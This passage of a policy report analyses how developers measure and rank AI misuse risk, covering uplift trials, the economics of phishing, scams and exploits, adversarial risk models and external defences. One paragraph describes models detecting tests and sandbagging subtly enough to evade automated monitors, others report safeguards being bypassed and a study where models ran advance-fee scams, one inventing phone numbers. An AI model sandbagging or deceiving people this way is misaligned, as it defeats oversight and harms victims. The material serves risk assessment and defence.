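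Bad advice explains some of it. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), reanalysed the trial's chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND. One task began with choices participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly, of whom 12 went on to succeed. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable combination of materials and method, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 41%, not 21%.

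People who chose correctly may have been more careful in general, so 41% is probably too high for the rest. Still, the reanalysis weakens the idea that practical skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect a future trial could find more uplift.

Scientists disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports them on one point, since more than half of the internet group grew cells, a task the researchers had expected novices to find hard. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the full sequence, even though somebody else had equipped the laboratory. Inexperience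 was still a substantial barrier in 2025, though part of that barrier was a lack of good advice, which better models can supply.

The danger would rise by a smaller proportion than uplift in the laboratory. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* judged that an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely if a repeat trial showed fivefold uplift. This is again opinion, but it is plausible because skill is only one of the obstacles an attacker faces.

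### Trials published in 2026

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, may already have been old when the paper was published. Half of the 157 participants had AI tools. On the easiest of three complete attacks, access to AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical training, but most of the trial's estimates weren't statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those tasks couldn't show whether AI helped, a problem Hong and colleagues also had.

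Novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning the model gave people enough skill or motivation to continue. If that holds outside the trial, such models may mainly increase the number of people who attempt attacks, which a test of completed attacks would largely miss.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by Amazon that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the four types that developers worry about most. The researchers set their criteria in advance, including who counted as a non-expert and what counted as "material" uplift. One group wrote attack plans with a model, another wrote them without it, and a third wrote them without it, then used it to revise them the next day. Experts graded the plans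 without knowing which group had written them. They rated some plans written with the model's help as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

The difference between those two findings is useful because a model can give expert-level explanations that the public could also find elsewhere. The test of revision is less convincing. No group revised its plans without the model, so extra time to think could explain some of the improvement on the second day. The researchers also measured the quality of plans, and the laboratory trial suggests that good plans are much easier to produce than good results.

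METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used much newer models on a task unrelated to misuse. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The result doesn't show how much Fable 5 would help a criminal, but comparing a new model with an older one is useful for release decisions, because the realistic alternative to a new model is now usually an older one.

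Comparing each model only with the last one can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If every release made a crime 1.3 times as likely to succeed, no single increase would look alarming, but after five releases the crime would be 3.7 times as likely to succeed. Developers therefore also need to compare people using the model with people who have no AI, even though the latter are becoming hard to find.

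### How results mislead

Weak elicitation, meaning a failure to draw out what a model can do, makes models look safer than they are. This is common, though the GPT-4 Turbo case was extreme. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the software around a leading model and raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. In human trials, participants may also fail to get the most out of a model. In the laboratory trial, two-fifths of the participants given models never uploaded a picture of their work, and in the study of computer-based biology, the models did better alone than novices did with the models' help.

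Trial participants who use a model poorly are realistic if the attacker of concern is a beginner acting on impulse, but not if the attacker has months to practise. A trial's results depend on how much training its participants had, so evaluators worried about patient attackers should give participants more training.

Safeguards can also lower measured uplift. Half of the people with AI in the cyber trial had requests refused, and 40% of those people had to follow up at least three times. The lower result is appropriate for judging a protected product but not an open-weight model. The Institute has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a developer also needs results from a version without them. Hong and colleagues obtained such results by switching off the models' safety filters, though this may not have been their reason for doing so.

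A saturated test, on which models already score near the top, no longer distinguishes well between them. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts on the Institute's laboratory troubleshooting questions. The experts scored 44%, so the best models scored about 83%, which leaves little room for a more dangerous successor to score noticeably higher. Every leading model the Institute tested also beat the experts, so comparing models with experts no longer helps decide which ones need a closer look.

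Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. When told to, they can also deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks while performing normally on harmless ones, which researchers call sandbagging. They can do this subtly enough to escape detection by automated monitors. When the Institute published its report, it had not caught a model sandbagging without instructions. The possibility of sandbagging mainly casts doubt on low scores, since a model can't fake a working attack. It also affects human trials, because a model could give participants poor advice.

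Relying on statistical significance can lead to a different mistake, which is treating an effect that a study failed to detect as no effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* noted in December 2024 that every study that used internet access as the comparison had found no significant increase in risk. Many of those studies were small, so "not significant" may mean only that they couldn't detect an increase. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2024 after a trial in which its model raised scores by amounts too small to reach significance. Insisting on significance before acting puts the burden of proof on those who suspect danger. That may be acceptable for fraud, where mistakes can be corrected, but when the risk is a pandemic, a developer would do better to ask whether an effect at the top of the confidence interval would be tolerable.

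Finally, human trials take so long that newer models have replaced the ones tested by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026. The cyber trial was published in May 2026, nearly ten months after the release of GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model it included. The Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling at least every eight months, so by then the best models could probably handle tasks more than twice as long. A developer can shorten the delay by preparing the tasks, the participants and the no-AI comparison before a model is ready, and then running only the group that uses the new model. This loses some of the protection of random assignment, but produces a result before the release decision is made.

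## Estimating profit and predicting how attackers will respond

A model can give real help with a crime so unprofitable that hardly anyone commits it. Uplift trials measure how much the model helps. To predict whether offenders will use that help, analysts also have to estimate what an attempt costs and earns, and how offenders will respond once defenders start to block them.

### The return on one attempt

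For a crime committed for money, the average return is:

return per attempt = (chance of success × gain) − cost − (chance of capture × penalty)

Suppose a fraudster spends $20 of labour on each target, succeeds with 1% of them and takes $1,000 from each victim. Ignoring the risk of being caught, each attempt brings in $10 on average, for a loss of $10. If a model cuts the cost of an attempt to $0.50, the average becomes a profit of $9.50. The success rate is still 1%, so a trial that measured only success rates would show no uplift, even though the model has made the fraud profitable.

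Now suppose a bank's new checks halve the success rate, and policing adds a 0.1% chance of a $5,000 penalty. Each measure costs the fraudster an average of $5 per attempt. Either one alone would leave a profit of $4.50, but both together would cause a loss of $0.50.

Defenders also have to block a much larger share of cheap attacks to make them unprofitable. According to *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), an attack pays only if its benefit, multiplied by the chance that the defender fails to block it, exceeds its cost. If an unblocked attempt brings in $10 on average and each attempt costs $5, blocking half of all attempts removes the profit. If the cost falls to $0.50, the defender has to block 95%, and at $0.05 it has to block 99.5%.

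### Why most possible attacks never happen

Most internet users ignore most security advice and still come to no harm in a typical year. The reason, according to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011), is that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

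In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of targets. Sending a generic scam email to twice as many people costs hardly any more, so the attack is scalable. An attack that involves researching each recipient first is not scalable, because doubling the number of recipients roughly doubles the cost. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that only a tiny fraction of users will ever face an attack that takes effort per person.

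An attacker who can't profitably target everyone has to pick out the people worth targeting, which is hard. Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative, and the attacker can't learn which ones work without first finding many victims.

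Then the attacker has to turn access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive a reversible payment and send it on by an irreversible route. Each mule can be used for one or two transfers. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not stolen passwords, limits this business. Stolen bank credentials sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

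Herley uses this reasoning to decide which attacks defenders can neglect. Everyone needs protection from scalable attacks. Among the rest, the best candidates to ignore are those where good victims are rare, hard to recognise or hard to make money from. Clear evidence that criminals are profiting from an attack overrides the theory.

The logic still holds, but language models have weakened the premise that work on individual targets doesn't scale. Herley's examples of such work include researching a target for a tailored email, guessing a password from someone's favourite team, and the long manipulation that follows a "Nigerian prince" message. A model can now do much of this cheaply, though it can't so easily supply money mules. For an AI developer, the capabilities to watch are therefore those that replace human effort on each target, help identify profitable victims, or make it easier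 to cash out.

### What automated phishing and scams earn

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 volunteers who had agreed to receive marketing emails but didn't know about the phishing. An AI tool researched each person in its groups and wrote them a personal email for about four cents. Doing the same work by hand took about 34 minutes per target.

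The researchers then estimated hourly profit. They assumed $136 per successful theft and subtracted what the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job. Nobody had good figures for how often a click leads to a theft, so they borrowed low, middle and high "conversion rates" from legitimate marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%). These are the results at average US wages:

| Method | Clicked the link | Minutes per email | Hourly profit: low | Middle | High |
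|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing email | 11.5% | 15 | −$34.20 | −$33.10 | −$29.60 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | 30 | −$33.70 | −$31.10 | −$22.90 |
| AI with human editing | 56.0% | 4.4 | −$24.60 | $7.40 | $108.80 |
| AI alone | 53.8% | 1 | −$11.20 | $65.70 | $309.60 |

The AI emails were no better than the experts' at getting clicks, so nearly all the extra profit comes from the time saved. Building the tool would cost about $16,120. A phisher earning Russian wages would recover that after roughly 10,000 targets at the middle conversion rate, or 54,000 at the low one.

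The calculation makes the human experts look much less profitable than they were, because it counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient when they wrote a single email to the whole group of about 25. Spreading the 30 minutes over 25 people gives the experts about $52 an hour at the middle rate, not far below the AI's figure. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse with a larger and more varied audience, which is plausible. If they are right, AI's advantage lies in reaching varied targets, which the trial was too small to test.

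The model also leaves out the attacker's risk of being caught. At the middle rate and US wages, an AI-written email earns about $1.09, so a 1-in-9,000 chance per email of a $10,000 penalty would wipe out the profit. The model doesn't count the time needed to turn a click into money either, so the researchers think their profit estimates are probably all too high.

Some of that later work is now cheap as well. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, prompted ten current models to play the seller in a common scam, in which someone offers free furniture online, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. The prompt used no jailbreak and never mentioned a scam. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running all 1,200 cost at most $18, or about 1.5 cents each. With a fee of $35, one payment in every 2,300 conversations would cover that cost.

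The payment rate is much less reliable than the cost estimate, because each model also played its own buyers, who were told to want the furniture. Squire left out the cost of creating marketplace and payment accounts, which may well be the real limit on such a business. The models also differed greatly, with Grok refusing every conversation and Kimi inventing phone numbers to reassure suspicious buyers. A scammer can choose a willing model, so the average refusal rate is a poor guide to what the scam would cost.

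### New ways to make an intrusion pay

Hackers have usually had to choose between breadth and depth. They could run one crude attack against millions of people or put a lot of work into one rich target. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models let them do both. Their reasoning starts from a simple equation:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

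A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper. Attackers therefore concentrate on popular software, and obscure programs stay safe despite being full of flaws. To see whether a model could change this, Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the code of 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 flaws, of which 19 were real and three were severe. The run cost $270, or $90 per severe flaw, not counting the human work of checking the reports. Even if an extension had 1,000 users and all of them became victims, an attacker would need at least nine cents from each to recover the $90. The researchers judged this unprofitable at the time.

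The researchers also looked at what an intruder does after breaking in. Ransomware encrypts victims' files because nearly everybody wants them back, but most people probably have something they would pay more to protect. The researchers gave a model the emails of 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and it correctly identified one who was having an affair with a colleague. Having the model read the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, again too much for routine blackmail.

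Both results are from early 2025, and the prices are most likely to have changed since. The researchers note that GPT-4o mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 and better at finding passwords in the emails. They also thought models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software, which is no longer true. Their point about errors has held up better. If 10% of attempts fail because the model imagines a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on large and varied groups of victims, which are profitable even at low success rates if each attempt is cheap enough.

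None of these calculations covers attackers who want something other than money. Heiding and colleagues mention the 2016 phishing of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, and say they can't put a price on such disruption. Costs still matter to these attackers because they have budgets.

### Why attackers are hard to model

Attackers adapt to defences, so their behaviour is harder to predict from past records than how often a pump will fail. The ransomware group Cl0p, for example, used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them, but now increasingly just steals them. A defence that looks for sudden encryption won't catch this, and old data on ransom payments become a poor guide to future ones.

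Attackers also hide their aims, costs and failures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) found little public information on how many groups carry out a given attack, how often they try or how often they fail. Victims' reports are also incomplete.

Averages can mislead because attackers differ greatly in skill and motive and concentrate on a few methods. USENIX (2018), a computing association, published field data showing that a handful of software flaws carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most others. Those data mainly cover untargeted attacks, so they reveal little about a government agency or terrorist group pursuing one victim.

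There may be no past cases of the worst attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, still treats such an event as hypothetical and offers nine predictions that later events could prove wrong. Making such predictions is reasonable when there is no data, but they don't provide an attack rate.

### The dispute over terrorism risk analysis

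Risk analysts argued about this problem long before language models. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) adapted probabilistic risk analysis, a method engineers had developed for systems such as nuclear power stations. The analyst draws a tree of events, gives each branch a probability and multiplies the probabilities along each path. In 2006, DHS used such a tree to rank biological agents that terrorists might use. Some branches were the terrorists' decisions, such as which agent to choose, and experts supplied probabilities for those too.

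The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, rejected this in a 2008 review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. It objected that terrorists choose actions to achieve a goal and adapt to what defenders do, so a model shouldn't assign their choices fixed probabilities as it would for a valve failure. The review advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until its faults were corrected, and recommended methods that treat the terrorist as an intelligent opponent.

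Barry Ezell and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They accepted that attackers adapt but argued that no single method was likely to be enough and that probabilities were still useful. A probability can express a defender's uncertainty about what a terrorist will do without implying that the terrorist acts at random. The proposed alternatives also need information that defenders rarely have, such as what the terrorist values and knows.

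Gerald Brown and Louis Anthony Cox's main objection, in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011), is that attackers act on their own information, not the defender's. Suppose a defender knows that one of ten routes works but not which one. Giving each route a 10% chance is sensible, but an attacker who quietly tests all ten will find the one that works and succeed nearly every time. Better-trained experts wouldn't fix this, because 10% was already the right estimate given what the defender knew. Brown and Cox recommended choosing protections that hold up under a range of assumptions about what the attacker knows.

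Brown and Cox's criticism holds for any forecast that keeps attack probabilities fixed while the defences change. But Ezell and colleagues are right that analysts can still use probabilities. An analyst can re-estimate them for each set of defences, though this takes more work and better judgement than filling in a probability tree once.

### What happens when the attacker can switch

An example shows how much the assumption matters. An attacker can use route A, which succeeds 50% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 30% of the time. Past attackers chose A in 80% of cases and B in 20%. A new safeguard cuts A's success rate to 10%.

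| | Fixed 80/20 choice | Attacker picks the best route |
|---|---|---|
| Before the safeguard | 46% | 50% |
| After protecting route A | 14% | 30% |
| After cutting route B to 10% as well | 10% | 10% |

The safeguard seems to reduce successful attacks by about 70% with fixed odds, but the reduction is only 40% against an attacker who switches, and the remaining risk is then more than twice the forecast.

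The error also distorts the next decision. Once route A has its safeguard, protecting route B appears to be worth only four percentage points if the developer assumes fixed odds, and the developer might reasonably spend the money elsewhere. If the attacker can switch routes, protecting B is worth 20 points, as much as the safeguard on A.

Real attackers fall between these extremes. Field evidence on displacement suggests that many ordinary offenders don't switch, and even a determined attacker may not know that B has become the better choice. A developer should give more weight to the right-hand column when the attacker is patient and skilled, or when a model can explain the alternative route.

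### Games, beliefs and expert judgement

Game theory replaces the fixed odds with an attacker who responds to the defences. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to its protections first and the attacker then picks the best reply. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) uses this kind of game to compare a defender who spends only on finding flaws with one who also spends on faster repair. In a case where attacks are cheap, adding faster repair cuts the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 in the model's time units, and the defender's total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. Part of the benefit comes from deterrence, since shorter intrusions are less worth attempting.

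In other games, stronger defences have drawbacks. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), more defence gives the attacker a stronger reason to invest in AI that wears the defence down. In *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, better defences can drive out ordinary attackers while increasing a highly capable attacker's reward for discovering a new route. Attacks could then become less frequent but more dangerous. These results follow from the models' assumptions, not from observations, but they are good reasons not to judge a safeguard only by counting incidents.

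Game theory's weakness is that the analyst has to specify the attacker's aims, costs and knowledge. Adversarial risk analysis addresses this by assigning probabilities to them. The defender lists several possible attackers, predicts what each would do against a given set of defences, and weights these predictions by how likely each attacker is. In the two-route example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 60% chance that the attacker will notice the safeguard and switch to B, and a 40% chance that they will continue with A. The attacker's expected success rate is then 22% (0.6 × 30% plus 0.4 × 10%). Unlike the 80/20 odds, this forecast changes when the defences change.

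Someone, usually an expert, still has to estimate the 60%. Structured methods make expert judgement easier to check, for example by having experts give a range and a reason as well as a best guess, but they can't provide knowledge that none of the experts has.

### Quantitative models of AI-enabled cybercrime

The most detailed attempt to put these pieces together for AI is the study by Murray and colleagues, most of whose lead researchers work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit. It estimates the yearly cost of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. Each estimate multiplies four factors:

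yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Modest increases therefore compound: if AI raised each factor by half, the yearly harm would be about five times as high.

To estimate the chance of success, the researchers divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. They assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails. They first used past incidents and expert review to estimate each factor for a world with almost no useful AI. Then they asked how the factors would change if attackers had a model able to solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Because the estimates are tied to benchmark tasks, a developer can enter a new model's test score and get an estimate of harm.

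No data connect benchmark scores to real crime, so the researchers needed people to estimate the link. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers. A computer then repeatedly drew values from the estimated ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

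The best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. None of the four factors was the largest contributor in every scenario, and attempts per attacker was not the largest in any. The simulated experts predicted that infrastructure and the risk of arrest would limit the number of attempts. This fits Herley's account of bottlenecks but is hard to reconcile with a scam conversation that costs 1.5 cents.

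AI seemed to reduce harm in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but some of this reduction is probably an artifact of how the simulated experts described their uncertainty. They argued that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. However, they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the no-AI estimates had. A small chance of enormous damage raises the average, so trimming that chance from the range lowers the expected harm even if nothing else changes.

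For the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiplied, so the humans' estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated experts'. The humans' estimates also had problems, such as one person's figure for AI-assisted attackers being a third of the no-AI figure, which that person had apparently overlooked.

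The phishing result deserves particular caution because neither benchmark tests persuasion. The study instead infers how well a model deceives people from how well it solves hacking puzzles. It also assumes that attackers have the model without its safeguards, and that defenders don't respond with AI of their own.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar model with ten routes to harm. The researchers started from a total for existing harm and chose figures for the ten routes that added up to it. Two routes dominate the results, which the paper describes as a modelling choice rather than a finding. A developer who prioritised those two routes because of these results would therefore be relying on the researchers' assumptions. The paper also acknowledges that the researchers guessed how much each form of release limits misuse, and it sets the benefit of AI to defenders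 at zero.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative judgements such as setting priorities. The results are useful for only some of these comparisons.

### When a rough ranking survives the uncertainty

A ranking can be reliable even when all its estimates are rough, as long as the gaps between them are large enough. Suppose analysts estimate that one misuse causes $500 million of harm a year and another causes $5 million, and either figure could be five times too high or too low. The first misuse then causes at least $100 million of harm and the second at most $25 million, so the ranking holds. If the second estimate were $200 million, the ranges would overlap heavily and the ranking would be unreliable.

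Errors that affect every item equally also don't change the ranking. In the phishing table, for example, nobody knows the true conversion rate, and the hourly profit from AI alone ranges from a loss of $11.20 to a gain of $309.60 depending on the rate assumed. But the four methods rank in the same order at all three rates.

Errors that affect only one item are much more likely to distort the ranking. Correcting the time counted for the human experts moves them from third place to second at the middle rate, well ahead of AI with human editing. For the same reason, nobody should compare a scenario scored by humans with one scored by a language model, since the first could rank higher just because of who scored it.

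If attackers can switch routes, a ranking of attack routes goes out of date when defences change. The developer has to rank the routes again after each major safeguard, assuming the attacker can choose any that remain.

Rare catastrophes are the hardest misuses to rank. A misuse that reliably causes $10 million of harm a year has the same expected harm as one with a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $10 billion. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the rare misuse has ten times the expected harm, and nobody could tell from past attacks which probability is right. A developer can still calculate the break-even probability, here 1 in 1,000, and ask whether anyone has good reason to think the true chance is lower. If nobody does, the developer shouldn't rank the common misuse above the rare one.

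## Judging whether misuse can be prevented or detected outside the model

If banks, platforms, suppliers or the police can stop a harm after a model has contributed to it, for example by reversing a stolen payment, restricting the model prevents less harm, so the capability can rank lower. Suppose two capabilities would each lead to $10 million of harm a year if nobody intervened. If banks stop 90% of the first harm and nobody can stop any of the second, restricting the model could prevent at most $1 million of harm a year from the first capability and $10 million from the second. The UCL defeatability score combines all defences, but a developer needs to know which ones work without its help.

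### The misuse chain

In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires the capabilities it requires, the misuse causes harm, and society responds.

The capabilities needed for misuse include more than AI. An influence campaign needs believable accounts and a chemical weapon needs chemicals, so a platform that verifies accounts acts at the same stage as a developer that filters requests. At the harm stage, a mail provider can screen out a message or a platform can label a faked video. Responses to harm include prosecution, refunds and changes to the rules. In 2019, for example, a Harvard student used GPT-2 to submit 1,001 comments to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, and officials took them seriously until the student told them how the comments were written. Partly because of this, the US government's comment portal later added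 tests to block automated submissions.

Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer intervening at the later stages because people there have more context. A developer can't tell whether a question about breaking into a network comes from a criminal or a security consultant, but the network's owner knows whether they hired a consultant.

They give three conditions that favour restricting the capability itself. The first is that later measures work badly. Hardly anything can stop a nuclear weapon after launch, so states try to limit who can build one. The second is that the harm is large, either in absolute terms or compared with the benefits. An app made to undress people in photographs has so little legitimate use that society would lose nothing by destroying it. The third is that the restriction barely affects legitimate users. An invisible watermark leaves a picture as useful as before but helps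 a platform recognise it later.

It isn't clear whether all three have to hold. The paper's abstract joins them with "and", but the main text treats each as a factor that strengthens the case. The looser reading makes more sense, since a nearly free watermark could be worthwhile even against a moderate harm.

### The trade-off in numbers

The Misuse-Use Tradeoff also has a formula, which multiplies two ratios:

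value ratio = (misuses ÷ uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly blocked) × (average effect on those misuses ÷ average effect on those uses)

The product is the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the restriction. The paper's equation for the targetedness ratio is correct, but its verbal definition is inverted. That definition divides the percentage fall in the value of uses by the percentage fall in harm, so a more accurate filter would get a lower score.

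Suppose a model has 1,000 misuses and a million legitimate uses worth $2 each. A filter catches 26% of the misuses and wrongly blocks 9% of the uses. (These percentages come from an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text, not from a misuse filter, but they will do for a mediocre detector.) If every block completely stops the misuse or destroys the value of the use, the results are:

| Harm per misuse | Misuses caught / uses blocked | Harm prevented | Value destroyed | Ratio |
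|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 26% / 9% | $1.3 million | $180,000 | 7.2 |
| $100 | 26% / 9% | $26,000 | $180,000 | 0.14 |
| $100 | 80% / 2% | $80,000 | $40,000 | 2 |

The first two rows use the same filter, but it does far more good than harm in one and the reverse in the other. A much better filter makes the restriction worthwhile even for the minor misuse.

Defences outside the model reduce the harm per misuse. If banks already prevent 90% of the losses in the first row, each misuse costs $500 instead of $5,000, and the ratio falls from 7.2 to 0.72, so the filter is no longer worth having. Displacement reduces the filter's average effect on misuses. If half of the blocked fraudsters switch to another model, the original ratio of 7.2 falls to 3.6. It stays above 1 as long as at least 14% of the blocked fraudsters give up.

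Even in the first row, the filter blocks 90,000 legitimate requests to stop 260 misuses, or about 346 for each misuse stopped. The burden falls on legitimate users, while the people it protects may never have used the model. The dollar values are also invented, and a developer can justify almost any filter by picking convenient ones.

### Toxins, images and phishing in 2026

Anderljung and Hazell applied their reasoning to three cases, which have since developed in different directions.

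The first began in 2021, when two researchers altered a drug-discovery model to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within hours it had listed more than 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known nerve agents. Anderljung and Hazell supported restricting such models because a chemical attack could happen almost anywhere, which makes the harm hard to limit afterwards. They thought controls on chemicals and on companies that make them to order probably mattered more, since someone has to produce a molecule before it can hurt anyone. The drug-discovery researchers had also used public data and software, so restricting one company's model would reduce the number of people with the capability, but some would still have it.

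Developers of general-purpose models can now intervene more effectively at the capability stage by removing hazardous material from the training data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that removing the material doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. Toxins should stay near the top of the list because the harm is still severe and later defences are still weak.

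For harmful images, Anderljung and Hazell doubted that filters on users' requests would work well. A filter might block "breast stroke" but allow a request for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid. They were more hopeful about watermarks that would help platforms identify AI images. Watermarks now look less promising for open-weight models, whose users can remove the watermark or run the model without it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also reports steep growth in "nudification", the faking of nude pictures of real people. Platforms can take images down and police can prosecute, but usually only after the victim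 has suffered. A developer of a new image model therefore shouldn't rank this capability low just because platforms have a takedown process.

In the phishing case, the model's output looks much like ordinary marketing, so blocking it would also block a lot of legitimate writing. Anderljung and Hazell expected the most effective measures to come at the harm stage. A mail filter can flag a sender whose address closely resembles one in the recipient's contacts, whether a person or a model wrote the message. The case for such measures is stronger now that a model can research and write a personal email for a few cents and fraudsters have many models to choose from. Phishing is therefore a fairly low priority for restrictions on model output but a high priority for work with mail providers and banks.

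### Marginal risk in six steps

A low ranking can also rest on the claim that a release adds little to risks that already exist. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for testing that claim and worked through them for two misuses:

| Step | Finding software flaws | Faked sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the people behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
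| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already had automated tools | People used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. Describe the existing defences | Layered security; payments for reporting flaws | Platforms remove known images |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no successful use by attackers | People had made vast numbers of images, some with models tuned to depict a specific person |
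| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models | Sites can remove specially tuned models, but nobody can contain models that run on a phone |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models already released |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded that the marginal risk from open models was low for finding software flaws and considerable for non-consensual sexual images. It also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps of its risk framework and found that six of the studies were incomplete. The studies weren't necessarily wrong, but on their own they didn't show that open models had increased the risk.

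The "low" verdict dates from February 2024 and needs redoing, because models have since become very good at finding flaws. The last step shows that the first assumption to check is that defenders have better tools than attackers. If they no longer do, the verdict no longer holds.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't weigh marginal risk against the benefits of release or cover threats that nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline is another problem, since comparing each model only with the last can hide a cumulative rise in risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers also use inconsistent baselines. The problem is worse for open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw them as they can closed models if the comparison turns out to be wrong, and each release permanently raises the baseline for the next. *Intolerable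 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging each open-weight release against the previous one a slippery slope.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms rather than as a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns against including competitors' expected future models in the baseline, since every company could then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

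### Societal adaptation

Defences outside the model can improve, and some researchers think much more effort should go into improving them. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm from a capability without changing who has it. They distinguish three kinds of measure and illustrate them with a criminal who uses AI-written phishing emails to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer:

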